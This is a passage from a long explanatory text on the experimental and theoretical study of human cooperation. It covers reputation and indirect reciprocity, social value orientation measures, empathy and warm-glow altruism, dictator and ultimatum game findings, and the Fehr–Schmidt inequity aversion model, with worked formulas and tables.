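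- The discriminator pays *c* as donor and, having a good record, receives *b* as recipient. The total is *b* − *c*.
- The defector pays nothing as donor. As recipient, the defector receives *b* only from donors who don't know the record, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The average total is (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The discriminator does better if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*. Subtracting *b* from both sides and changing signs gives *qb* > *c*, or

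q > c / b

The chance of knowing a partner's record has to exceed the cost of helping (*c*) divided by the benefit to the recipient (*b*). If helping costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, donors have to know the record more than a quarter of the time. The formula matches Hamilton's rule in biology, by which natural selection favors helping relatives if their relatedness exceeds *c* / *b*.

Defectors also start with a good record and profit from it until their first refusal, so the game has to last long enough for a bad record to outweigh this advantage. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*) / (*bq* − *c*). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, this threshold is 3 rounds if donors know the record half the time, but 11 rounds if they know it 30% of the time.

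Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation was also never permanent when strategies could change at random. As long as everybody helps, discriminators and indiscriminate helpers earn the same, so indiscriminate helpers can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them until discriminators return.

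### When a refusal is justified

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge a flaw in image scoring. A discriminator who refuses to help a known defector loses points, just as the defector did for refusing honest people. The next donor sees only the refusal and may turn the discriminator away. Helping the defector would protect the discriminator's score, but if everyone did so, defectors would still receive help.

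The economist Robert Sugden had described a way around this in 1986. In his model, players begin in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help someone who is also in good standing, so they can refuse a defector and keep their standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for rules of this kind, examining all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging donors and a rule for deciding whom to help, where everyone's record is either good or bad. Eight combinations, now called the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted defectors. The table shows the new record they give the donor.

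| Donor's old record | Recipient's record | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Rules differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Rules differ | Rules differ |

The leading eight rules agree on five of the cases. Each of the other three can be judged good or bad, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Image scoring rates all helping as good and all refusing as bad, so it disagrees with the leading eight about a good donor who refuses a bad recipient.

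The drawback of these rules is that an onlooker has to know the recipient's record as well as what the donor did. Nowak and Sigmund warned that someone who sees a justified refusal without knowing the recipient's record may take it for a selfish one, and that such errors can spread. The leading eight avoid this problem on the assumption that everyone agrees on everyone's record. In simulations that Christian Hilbe and colleagues published in 2018, players formed their own opinions from incomplete and sometimes mistaken observations. Disagreements then multiplied, and the leading eight often failed to sustain cooperation.

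### Reputation among real people

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the basic idea with money. Players could see others' earlier decisions when choosing whether to give to them, and were unlikely to have a favor returned by the same person. People who had been generous to others received donations more often. The game lasted only six rounds, so it could not show whether cooperation would survive for long.

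A follow-up by Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people use image scoring or standing. The researchers placed a player who never gave anything in each group and watched how the others treated those who refused to give to this player. On the whole, people did not excuse the refusals as standing requires, perhaps because keeping track of who refused whom takes too much memory. The flaw in image scoring is therefore a problem for people too. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, found that being generous to strangers benefited players only when they could also punish unhelpful strangers, rather than just refuse to help them.

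In 2002 Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck used reputation to keep contributions from declining in a public goods game. Groups of six students alternated between rounds of the public goods game and rounds in which they could help each other individually. Anyone who gave little to the common fund risked getting little help in the next round. Contributions stayed high as long as the games alternated, and everyone earned more. When the players knew that no more helping rounds would follow, contributions quickly fell to zero.

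In the experiments reported in *Nice Guys Finish First* (2006), Charlie Hardy and Mark Van Vugt found that people gave more to their group when the others could see their contributions. The most generous members gained the highest status, and others chose them most often as partners for a further task. Members gained more status when giving cost them more. On this account, people may compete to appear generous because they benefit from being chosen as partners.

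A field experiment by Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) is the best evidence that reputation matters outside the laboratory. They worked with a California electricity company that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners when a blackout threatened. This was a real public goods game, because everyone benefits from avoiding a blackout whether or not they take part. The experiment covered 2,413 residents, with sign-up sheets posted in shared areas of their housing. On some sheets residents wrote their name and apartment number, and on others only a code that meant nothing to their neighbors.

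Three times as many people signed up when their neighbors could see who had done so. The effect was more than four times that of the $25 the company had previously offered. It was also stronger among homeowners than among renters, who have less reason to care what their neighbors will think of them in a few years.

### Pictures of eyes

Some researchers went further and claimed that people behave better when they merely feel watched. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that people gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen showed a pair of stylized eyes. The following year, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested the idea in a university coffee room where people put money for their drinks into an unsupervised box. Above the price list, the researchers hung a picture that alternated each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times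 as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. If a picture could do this, concern for reputation would have to be largely automatic, since people know that a picture can't affect their reputation.

Most of the early experiments were small, and the claim that pictures of eyes make people more generous has not held up. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments in two meta-analyses, one on how much people gave and one on whether they gave anything, and found no effect in either. In 2019, Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behavior, such as littering or theft, by about 35% across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants. Eyes on a poster may remind people of a rule, or suggest that someone really is checking, without making them more generous. Neither result casts doubt on the experiments with real observers,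 whose opinion can have consequences.

### A good name as a means or an end

People who want a good reputation only for its benefits should stop caring about it once it can bring no more. Milinski's students behaved this way when they stopped contributing before the end of the game. Economists have run a helping game in which only half of the players had a public record at any one time. Players helped considerably more while they had a record, so much of their helping was aimed at building a reputation. But players without a record still helped sometimes, and favored people who had helped others. They had no reputation to protect, so they must have had some other motive, such as a sense of fairness. Players who helped strategically earned more than those who did not, which makes it harder to explain how non-strategic helping evolved.

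Other evidence suggests that people mind what others think even when it can't affect them. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes had people decide how to split $10 with a stranger in a dictator game, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger ever learning that there had been anything to share. About a third accepted, though they could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the stranger $1. Almost nobody took the $9 when the stranger would not have known about the game in any case. Those who left gave up a dollar to avoid disappointing the stranger, even though the players were anonymous and the stranger could do nothing to them.

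This still doesn't prove that people value a good name in itself. In everyday life a bad impression often has consequences, and people may bring the habit of avoiding one into the laboratory, where it serves no purpose. Evolution or upbringing could also have given people a real dislike of being thought selfish, because those who had it usually did well. They would then want a good name for its own sake, even though the wish arose because it was useful. A learning agent starts without either the habit or the dislike. Its designer can reward a good reputation directly, as researchers later did in Clean Up to model human groups, or let the agent learn whether a good reputation brings it other rewards.

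## Social value orientation and altruism: research from 1968 onwards

The students in the one-shot game in Zurich differed a lot in what they gave, and concern for reputation cannot explain this, since nobody could reward or blame them later. Psychologists use the term social value orientation (SVO) for the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own, and they have tried to measure it since the late 1960s. This weight describes how much someone will give up for others but not why, so psychologists and economists have also argued about whether people ever help purely for the other person's sake.

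### Choosing between allocations

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of motives, because a player who defects may want more money or may want to beat the other player. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock separated these goals with decomposed games, in which one person chooses between ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else, and the other person makes no choice. Messick and McClintock distinguished three goals: getting the most for oneself, getting the most for both together, and getting as far ahead of the other as possible.

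Paul Van Lange and colleagues later put nine such choices into a standard test, the Triple-Dominance Measure. A typical item looks like this:

| Option | You get | The other gets | Total | Your lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 80 | 560 | 400 |
| B | 540 | 280 | 820 | 260 |
| C | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |

An individualistic person chooses B. A competitive person chooses A, giving up 60 points to be further ahead. A cooperative person, whom psychologists usually call prosocial, chooses C. C has the highest total and is the only equal split, so we cannot tell from this choice whether the person wanted a high total or equality.

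### Motives as angles

Donald Griesinger and James Livingston turned these types into a continuous scale in 1973. On a chart with your own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, a motive is a direction, and you prefer whichever option lies furthest in that direction. The angle θ from the horizontal axis describes the motive. At 0° only your own outcome counts, at 45° both outcomes count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. At −45° you value your own gain and the other's loss equally. The Ring Measure, a test with 24 choices between pairs of allocations, is named after the ring that the possible directions form.

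The distance of an option in the direction θ is:

utility = cos(θ) × own outcome + sin(θ) × other's outcome

Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) likewise define SVO by the weights people give to their own outcome and the other person's. Computer scientists later used the angle to set the rewards of learning agents. Dividing the weighted sum by cos(θ), which is positive for angles between −90° and 90°, gives a form that is easier to read: own outcome + tan(θ) × other's outcome. An angle of 14.0° means one point for the other person is worth a quarter of a point for yourself.

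In the item above, C scores higher than B when 480 + 480 × tan(θ) > 540 + 280 × tan(θ), which means tan(θ) > 0.3, or an angle above about 16.7°. The item therefore puts someone at 20° in the same category as someone at 60°, although they may behave differently in a social dilemma.

### From given to effective payoffs

Harold Kelley and John Thibaut explained in 1978 how such a motive affects behavior in a game. The "given" matrix contains the situation's payoffs. People transform it according to what they care about, then act on the resulting "effective" matrix. The table shows this transformation for the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, using three angles.

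| What happens | Payoffs (you, other) | Your utility at 0° | At 20° | At 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.85 | 4.24 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0, 5 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 3.54 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 5, 0 | 5.00 | 4.70 | 3.54 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.41 |

The angles at which cooperation becomes the better choice follow from comparing the rows. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when

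5 sin(θ) > cos(θ) + sin(θ)

4 sin(θ) > cos(θ)

tan(θ) > 1/4, so θ > 14.0°

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when

3 cos(θ) + 3 sin(θ) > 5 cos(θ)

3 sin(θ) > 2 cos(θ)

tan(θ) > 2/3, so θ > 33.7°

Above 33.7° both conditions hold and cooperation is the dominant strategy, while below 14.0° defection is dominant. Between these angles, at 20° for example, a player should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. This is because a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point to bring the other player 4, while one who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 to bring the other player only 3. Conditional cooperators do the opposite, and the formula cannot describe them because it has no term for how the other player has behaved.

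### The slider measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test that gives a finer score than the older ones. It has six main items, each a line of possible allocations on which people mark the one they like best. On one of them, you can take any amount from 50 to 100, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The score uses the average amounts across all six items:

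SVO angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible averages 70 for self and 86.7 for the other. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 20 and 36.7, which gives an angle of 61.4°. Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and angles below −12.04° as competitive.

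Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people in three sessions a week apart. About 59% of classifications across the three tests they compared were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. Slider scores one week apart correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.60 for Ring Measure scores two weeks apart. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent assessment of 88 students over a longer interval, also found the slider the most reliable of the three tests. However, the slider sorts random answers unevenly into the categories, so careless participants can distort the results.

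A person's slider score can differ from their θ in the utility formula. Someone who followed the formula exactly would always mark one end of a line, except where they were indifferent. Over the six items, anyone with a θ between 0° and 22° would score 7.8°, and anyone with a θ between 24° and 44° would score 37.1°. The two thresholds for cooperation, 14.0° and 33.7°, fall inside these ranges, so two people with the same score could play the prisoner's dilemma differently even if the formula described both perfectly.

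Many people choose points between the ends, which suggests they care about something the formula leaves out, such as equality. Nine extra items test for this by having people choose between equal shares and the largest total. Murphy and colleagues found that, of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% were closer to wanting the largest total. A dislike of inequality is a separate explanation of giving, and economists have their own models of it.

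### How well it predicts cooperation

Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled the earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of people were prosocial and half cooperated, that correlation would mean that 65% of the prosocial people cooperated, compared with 35% of the others. The correlation was 0.39 in experiments without payment and 0.23 in those with payment, perhaps because it is easy to look generous when the points are worth nothing. It was somewhat higher when people had to give to a common fund (0.29) than when they had to hold back from taking (0.22). Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 when 100 people took the slider test and then played a prisoner's dilemma for money.

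In another meta-analysis, Pletzer et al. (2018) found that prosocial people expect more cooperation from others than individualistic or competitive people do. These expectations accounted for only part of the link between SVO and cooperation.

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six economic games. No trait had an overall correlation with prosocial behavior above 0.26, so SVO's modest record is not unusual. They also cite evidence that people's behavior correlates at about 0.7 to 0.8 when they play the same game twice, but at only about 0.4 between different games. Much of what people do therefore depends on the game, which a single weight for other people's outcomes cannot capture.

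We can learn little about people's motives from a correlation between SVO and cooperation. The slider item in which the two shares add up to 150 is itself a dictator game, so researchers are partly using giving in one task to predict giving in another. Someone could score high out of sympathy or to avoid guilt about keeping more.

### Does empathy make people selfless?

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to separate such motives experimentally. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that people who feel empathy for someone want to benefit that person as an end in itself. Empathy here means feelings such as compassion and tenderness. Helpers may feel good afterwards, but on this view this is a side effect and not their goal.

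A rival explanation is that people help because they find it unpleasant to see someone suffer and want the unpleasantness to stop. In 1981 Batson and colleagues tested this with 44 female students, who watched a woman called Elaine, actually an actor on videotape, appear to receive electric shocks. Some students had read questionnaire answers suggesting that Elaine was very similar to them, which was meant to increase their empathy, while others had read answers suggesting that she was very different. Some knew that they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and others expected to watch all ten. After the second round, the experimenter asked the students whether they would take Elaine's place.

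If people help only to relieve their own distress, fewer should help when they can leave. If they help because they want Elaine to stop suffering, being able to leave should matter less, since leaving does not end her suffering. The table shows how many offered to take the shocks.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |

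Being able to leave made a large difference only to the students who thought Elaine was unlike them. Batson predicted this result, although each percentage is based on just 11 people. The experiment also does not rule out other selfish motives, because a student who left might still have felt guilty or expected the experimenter to disapprove.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that they help others in order to feel better. They gave some participants a placebo and told them it would temporarily freeze their mood. Participants who felt empathy but believed that helping could not improve their mood were less willing to help. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected something else to cheer them up soon. Among participants who felt empathy, those who expected this helped just as much as those who didn't,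 even though they didn't need to help to feel better.

People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's happiness. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three experiments on this by Batson's group. In the first, some participants expected that if they helped a young woman, they would hear whether her situation had improved, while others knew they would never find out. Participants who felt empathy did not help more when they expected to hear the outcome.

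In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that by the 1990s even some of Batson's opponents had accepted the evidence for selfless motives as credible. But they object that his group had ruled out selfish motives one at a time, each in a different situation. Guilt might matter in one situation and sadness in another, so showing that sadness was not the reason people helped in one experiment doesn't rule it out in others.

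They also proposed a new explanation, that people who take another person's perspective may come to see part of themselves in that person. Helping would then partly be helping oneself. The researchers call this feeling "oneness". In their first study, 90 students thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students then chose how much they would help. Their options ranged from doing nothing or handing over an apartment guide to more demanding ones, such as offering a place to stay. Across three studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

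This does not settle the question, because participants in the eviction study only imagined the situation, and people who feel close to someone usually feel both oneness and empathy. It is also debatable whether oneness makes help selfish. A student who offers a friend a bed still gives up space and privacy, and still knows that the friend is the one who was evicted. In experiments published in 1997, Batson and colleagues found no evidence that a merging of self and other explained why empathy increased helping.

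In a reply that the National Humanities Center (2009) published online, Batson wrote that much helping is clearly not altruistic. He thought the helping seen in young children and other primates probably does not come from empathy, and he left open whether altruism has other sources. His experiments are therefore weak evidence about anonymous money games, in which people know almost nothing about the recipient.

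### The warm glow of giving

Economists approached the same question through donations. A person who cares only about how much a charity receives should not mind who pays. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that people also get something from the act of giving, a "warm glow". The donor's utility is:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here *x* is what the donor spends on themselves, *G* is everything the charity receives, and *g* is the donor's own gift. The gift counts twice, once as part of *G* and once on its own. A pure altruist cares only about *x* and *G*, and someone who gives purely for the warm glow cares only about *x* and *g*. Andreoni used the term "impure altruist" for someone who cares about all three.

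Taxes can be used to tell these motives apart. In an invented example, a donor has $100 and the charity already has $20 from elsewhere. The government then taxes the donor $10 and gives it to the charity. In the table, each kind of donor is assumed to maximise the product of the things they care about.

| What the donor maximizes | Gift before tax | Gift after tax | Charity's total before | Charity's total after |
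|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* × *G* (pure altruist) | $40 | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| *x* × *G* × *g* (impure altruist) | $63.80 | $56.10 | $83.80 | $86.10 |
| *x* × *g* (warm glow only) | $50 | $45 | $70 | $75 |

The pure altruist gives exactly $10 less, because the tax has already made $10 of their gift for them, and the charity gains nothing. With a warm glow, a tax payment is a poor substitute for a gift, so the donor cuts back by less and the charity gains. Andreoni argued that such incomplete crowding out fits the evidence better, and studies of real donations have indeed found that private gifts usually fall by much less than public funding rises. (This crowding out concerns the amount people give, whereas the parents in Haifa lost some of their motive to be on time.)

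Andreoni's warm glow can include guilt, sympathy and social pressure as well as pleasure, and all of these enter the formula through *g*. The formula can therefore show that people care about their own part in a good outcome, but not whether they enjoy giving or would feel bad about refusing. The SVO formula has no equivalent of *g*, so it counts the other person's gain equally whether you caused it or merely heard about it.

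### How much dictators give

The dictator game seems to measure generosity directly, because the recipient has no say. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

These figures do not fit the SVO formula well. Giving a dollar usually costs the giver a dollar, so the formula predicts that a person below 45° will give nothing and a person above 45° will give everything. Only about four in ten people did either. The many even splits suggest that people were following an idea of fairness or wanted to appear fair.

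Small changes to the game also have large effects. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in the 1990s that giving fell by about half when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Todd Cherry and colleagues found in 2002 that giving almost disappeared when dictators had earned the money by answering quiz questions. By contrast, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey found in 1999 that average giving rose to 52% when dictators could see the recipients and learned something about them, although the recipients could not identify the dictators.

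### Excuses not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) tested whether dictators really want a fair result. In the basic version, dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

In a second version, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but did not know what the other person would get. The other person's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but almost half did not. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only a little over a third chose the equal split.

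No fixed SVO angle can explain both results. Choosing $5 each over $6 for oneself and $1 for the other person costs the dictator $1 and gives the other person $4 more, so only a dictator with an angle above 14.0° would do it. But anyone above 14.0° should also click the button, because the information is free and might change their decision. People who would have shared if they had known the payoffs, but preferred not to find out, must have cared about something besides those payoffs.

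The Marginal Revolution blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a further version in which two dictators chose at the same time and the third person received only $1 if both chose selfishly. Neither dictator could be singled out for blame afterwards, and both were much more likely to choose selfishly than in the basic game, even though either could have guaranteed a fair result alone.

Later studies have largely confirmed the effect of hidden payoffs. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated it in a double-blind experiment, so it does not depend on wanting to impress the experimenter. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of people avoid easily available information about how their choice affects others, and that this lowers altruistic behavior by 15.6 percentage points.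 But the share who avoid this information varies with the design of the experiment, and in one experiment 78% of dictators chose to see it.

### When dictators can also take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied the options available to the dictator. In the standard version, both players had $5 and one of them, the dictator, could give the other any part of an additional $5. About 71% of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did.

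A person who prefers giving $2 to keeping everything should still prefer it when taking is also possible. The option to take may appeal to people who gave nothing before, but it gives generous people no obvious reason to stop giving. One explanation is that dictators infer from their options what is expected of them. Keeping everything is the meanest choice when they can only give, but it looks fairly decent when they can also take. Nicholas Bardsley reported similar results in 2008 and argued that much of the giving in dictator games is a product of the experiment.

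Engel's meta-analysis found that a taking option had no significant effect on giving, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalyzed the data in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduced giving. The rest of Engel's results held up.

These experiments still suggest that people care somewhat about others. Many of List's dictators took less than they could have, and Hoffman's double-blind procedure halved giving but did not end it. People also seem to dislike taking from others more than they like giving to them. In later dictator games with the same possible outcomes, recipients tended to do better when dictators had to take money to reach a selfish result. Defenders of altruism can also argue that the standard dictator game is a poor test of it, since the recipient is a stranger with no particular need. In Bohnet and Frey's experiment, dictators gave more when they knew more about the recipient,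 which fits Batson's view that concern for others depends on empathy.

Skeptics can argue that much apparent generosity comes from a wish to appear decent, to others or to oneself. Some people avoided free information even in a double-blind experiment, where they could deceive only themselves. Skeptics can also attribute almost any act of helping to a private reward, such as relief or pride. But that argument becomes weaker as it becomes harder to test, and it doesn't explain why the reward should depend on another person's welfare.

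The taking and hidden-information experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that each person gives other people's outcomes one fixed weight. In the slider test, people see exactly what the other person will get and have no excuse for ignoring it. A high score therefore shows how they choose under those conditions, and they may give much less when they can avoid finding out how their choice affects the other person.

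## Inequity aversion: experiments and models from 1982 onwards

Many people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, even though rejection costs both players money. A purely selfish person should accept any offer above zero, and so should someone who also cares about the other player's earnings. Economists often explain the rejections by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Inequality is disadvantageous for a person who has less than others and advantageous for a person who has more.

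### The first ultimatum experiment

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that it began with a grant of 1,000 German marks and a wish to study the simplest possible form of bargaining. In each of 21 pairs, a proposer suggested how to divide a sum of 4 to 10 marks. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. A week later, with some experience of the game, they offered 32% on average, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

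In later experiments, proposers usually offered 40 to 50%, and responders turned down offers of 20% about half the time. Larger sums made little difference. When Lisa Cameron let Indonesian students divide about three months' income, most proposers still offered at least 40%.

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton doubted in 1985 that these results applied broadly to bargaining. In their version, players first bargained over 100 pence, and a responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer over only 25 pence. Self-interested proposers should therefore offer about 25 pence, and responders should accept. Proposers most often offered 50, but when responders later played as proposers, they most often offered 25. However, the students had read in their instructions that they would be doing the experimenters a favor by maximizing their winnings. Güth and Reinhard Tietz then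 tested two-round games in which self-interested players should agree on a 90–10 split, but offers stayed far from it.

Proposers may make generous offers only because they fear rejection. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested this in 1995 with a game in which a responder who rejected an offer lost their own share, while the proposer kept theirs. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that self-interest predicts. Fear of rejection therefore explains much of the generosity in the ordinary ultimatum game, but it doesn't explain why responders reject offers or why some people give in dictator games.

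### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

Almost all participants in the early experiments were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Players were anonymous, played once and divided at least a day's wages.

| Society | Average offer | Rejections |
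|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |

The highest average offer, 57%, came from Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. No society fitted the selfish model completely, but responders in about half of the societies behaved roughly as it predicts. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30%.

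Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together in daily life. A person's age, sex or wealth did not consistently predict their behavior. With only 15 societies, it is hard to know whether markets make people fairer or fairer people trade more.

The Gnau and their neighbors the Au rejected offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it, so these responders may have been avoiding a debt. But *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2004) reports such rejections in China as well.

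### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The best-known model of inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. If xᵢ is the payoff of player i in a group of n players, that player's utility is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other players j. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the total amount by which the player is behind those who have more, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by α, the aversion to being behind. The third is the total amount by which the player is ahead of those who have less, divided by the same number and multiplied by β, the aversion to being ahead.

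Suppose you have 10 tokens and the other three players have 16, 10 and 4. You are 6 behind one player and 6 ahead of another, and each gap counts as 6/3 = 2. If your α is 1 and your β is 0.5, your utility is 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The gaps between the other players don't affect your utility, because people in this model compare others' payoffs only with their own.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt accept that such people exist but leave them out, because including them would hardly change the predictions. They set no upper limit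 on α. Someone with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from a richer player.

With two players, the formula can be rearranged to look like the one for social value orientation:

- When you are ahead: (1 − β) × own outcome + β × other's outcome
- When you are behind: (1 + α) × own outcome − α × other's outcome

The same person thus gives the other player's outcome a positive weight when ahead and a negative weight when behind, which a single SVO angle cannot represent.

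Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β to match typical ultimatum results:

| Parameter | Value | Share of people | Behavior in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 30% | Accepts any offer |
| α | 0.5 | 30% | Accepts 1/4 or more |
| α | 1 | 30% | Accepts 1/3 or more |
| α | 4 | 10% | Accepts 4/9 or more |
| β | 0 | 30% | Offers 1/3 |
| β | 0.25 | 30% | Offers 4/9 |
| β | 0.6 | 40% | Offers 1/2 |

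Even a selfish proposer offers a third of the money here. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, so the proposer expects to keep 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of the money. Every responder would accept 4/9, but the proposer would keep only 5/9, or about 0.56. Six in ten would accept 1/4, which gives the proposer an expected 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45.

### Predictions for three games

The acceptance thresholds in the table follow directly from the formula. Let the money be 1 and the responder's share be s, which is below one half. The proposer then gets 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives both players 0, so the responder accepts if

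s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2α) ≥ α

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 1, a responder who accepts $3 out of $10 gets a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, so the responder rejects the offer. Accepting $4 gives 4 − 2 = 2, so the responder accepts. The smallest acceptable offer approaches one half of the total as α grows but never reaches it. The model cannot explain why the Gnau rejected offers of more than half, because a responder with a β below 1 always prefers getting more than the proposer to getting nothing.

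In the public goods game from the first section, contributing a token costs you 0.6 and lowers your payoff by one token relative to every other player's. If you are ahead of all of them, this reduces your discomfort by β, and otherwise by less. So if your β is below 0.6, you contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

One such player is enough to stop the other three from contributing. Suppose the three contribute equally and one of them considers holding back a token. This raises that player's payoff by 0.6. It also narrows the gap to the free rider, which adds α/3 to the player's utility, but puts the player ahead of the other two contributors, which subtracts 2β/3. Since α is at least as large as β, the player gains at least 0.6 − β/3, which is always positive. All three have this reason to give less, so contributions fall to zero.

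Under the assumed distribution, only 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of groups of four would contain no such player. The prediction fits the end of these games fairly well, since 73% of the 1,042 people in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected gave nothing in the final round. It doesn't explain why people contribute in the earlier rounds and stop only gradually.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the other player cooperates, you therefore get 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when β is 0.4 or more. If the other player defects, you get −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so you always defect. For an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, your utilities are:

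| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | −5 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 1 |

If both players are like this, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Each wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The threshold of 0.4 corresponds to an SVO angle of 33.7°, because 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 = tan(33.7°). But unlike an inequity-averse player, someone above that angle would also cooperate with a defector.

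Willing players may still fail to cooperate if they don't trust each other. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is better in this example when 3p − 5(1 − p) > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 6/7 (about 86%). With an α of 0 and the same β, the threshold would be 50%, so a stronger dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder.

Moving in turn removes much of this uncertainty. Even a selfish first player has a reason to cooperate if the second is likely to cooperate in return. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first players cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

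The model also explains why people who reject unfair offers can look selfish in a market. Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to make one responder the best offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting nearly all the money. A losing proposer gets nothing and cannot prevent the inequality, so even a very inequity-averse proposer does better by outbidding the others.

### Paying to punish free riders

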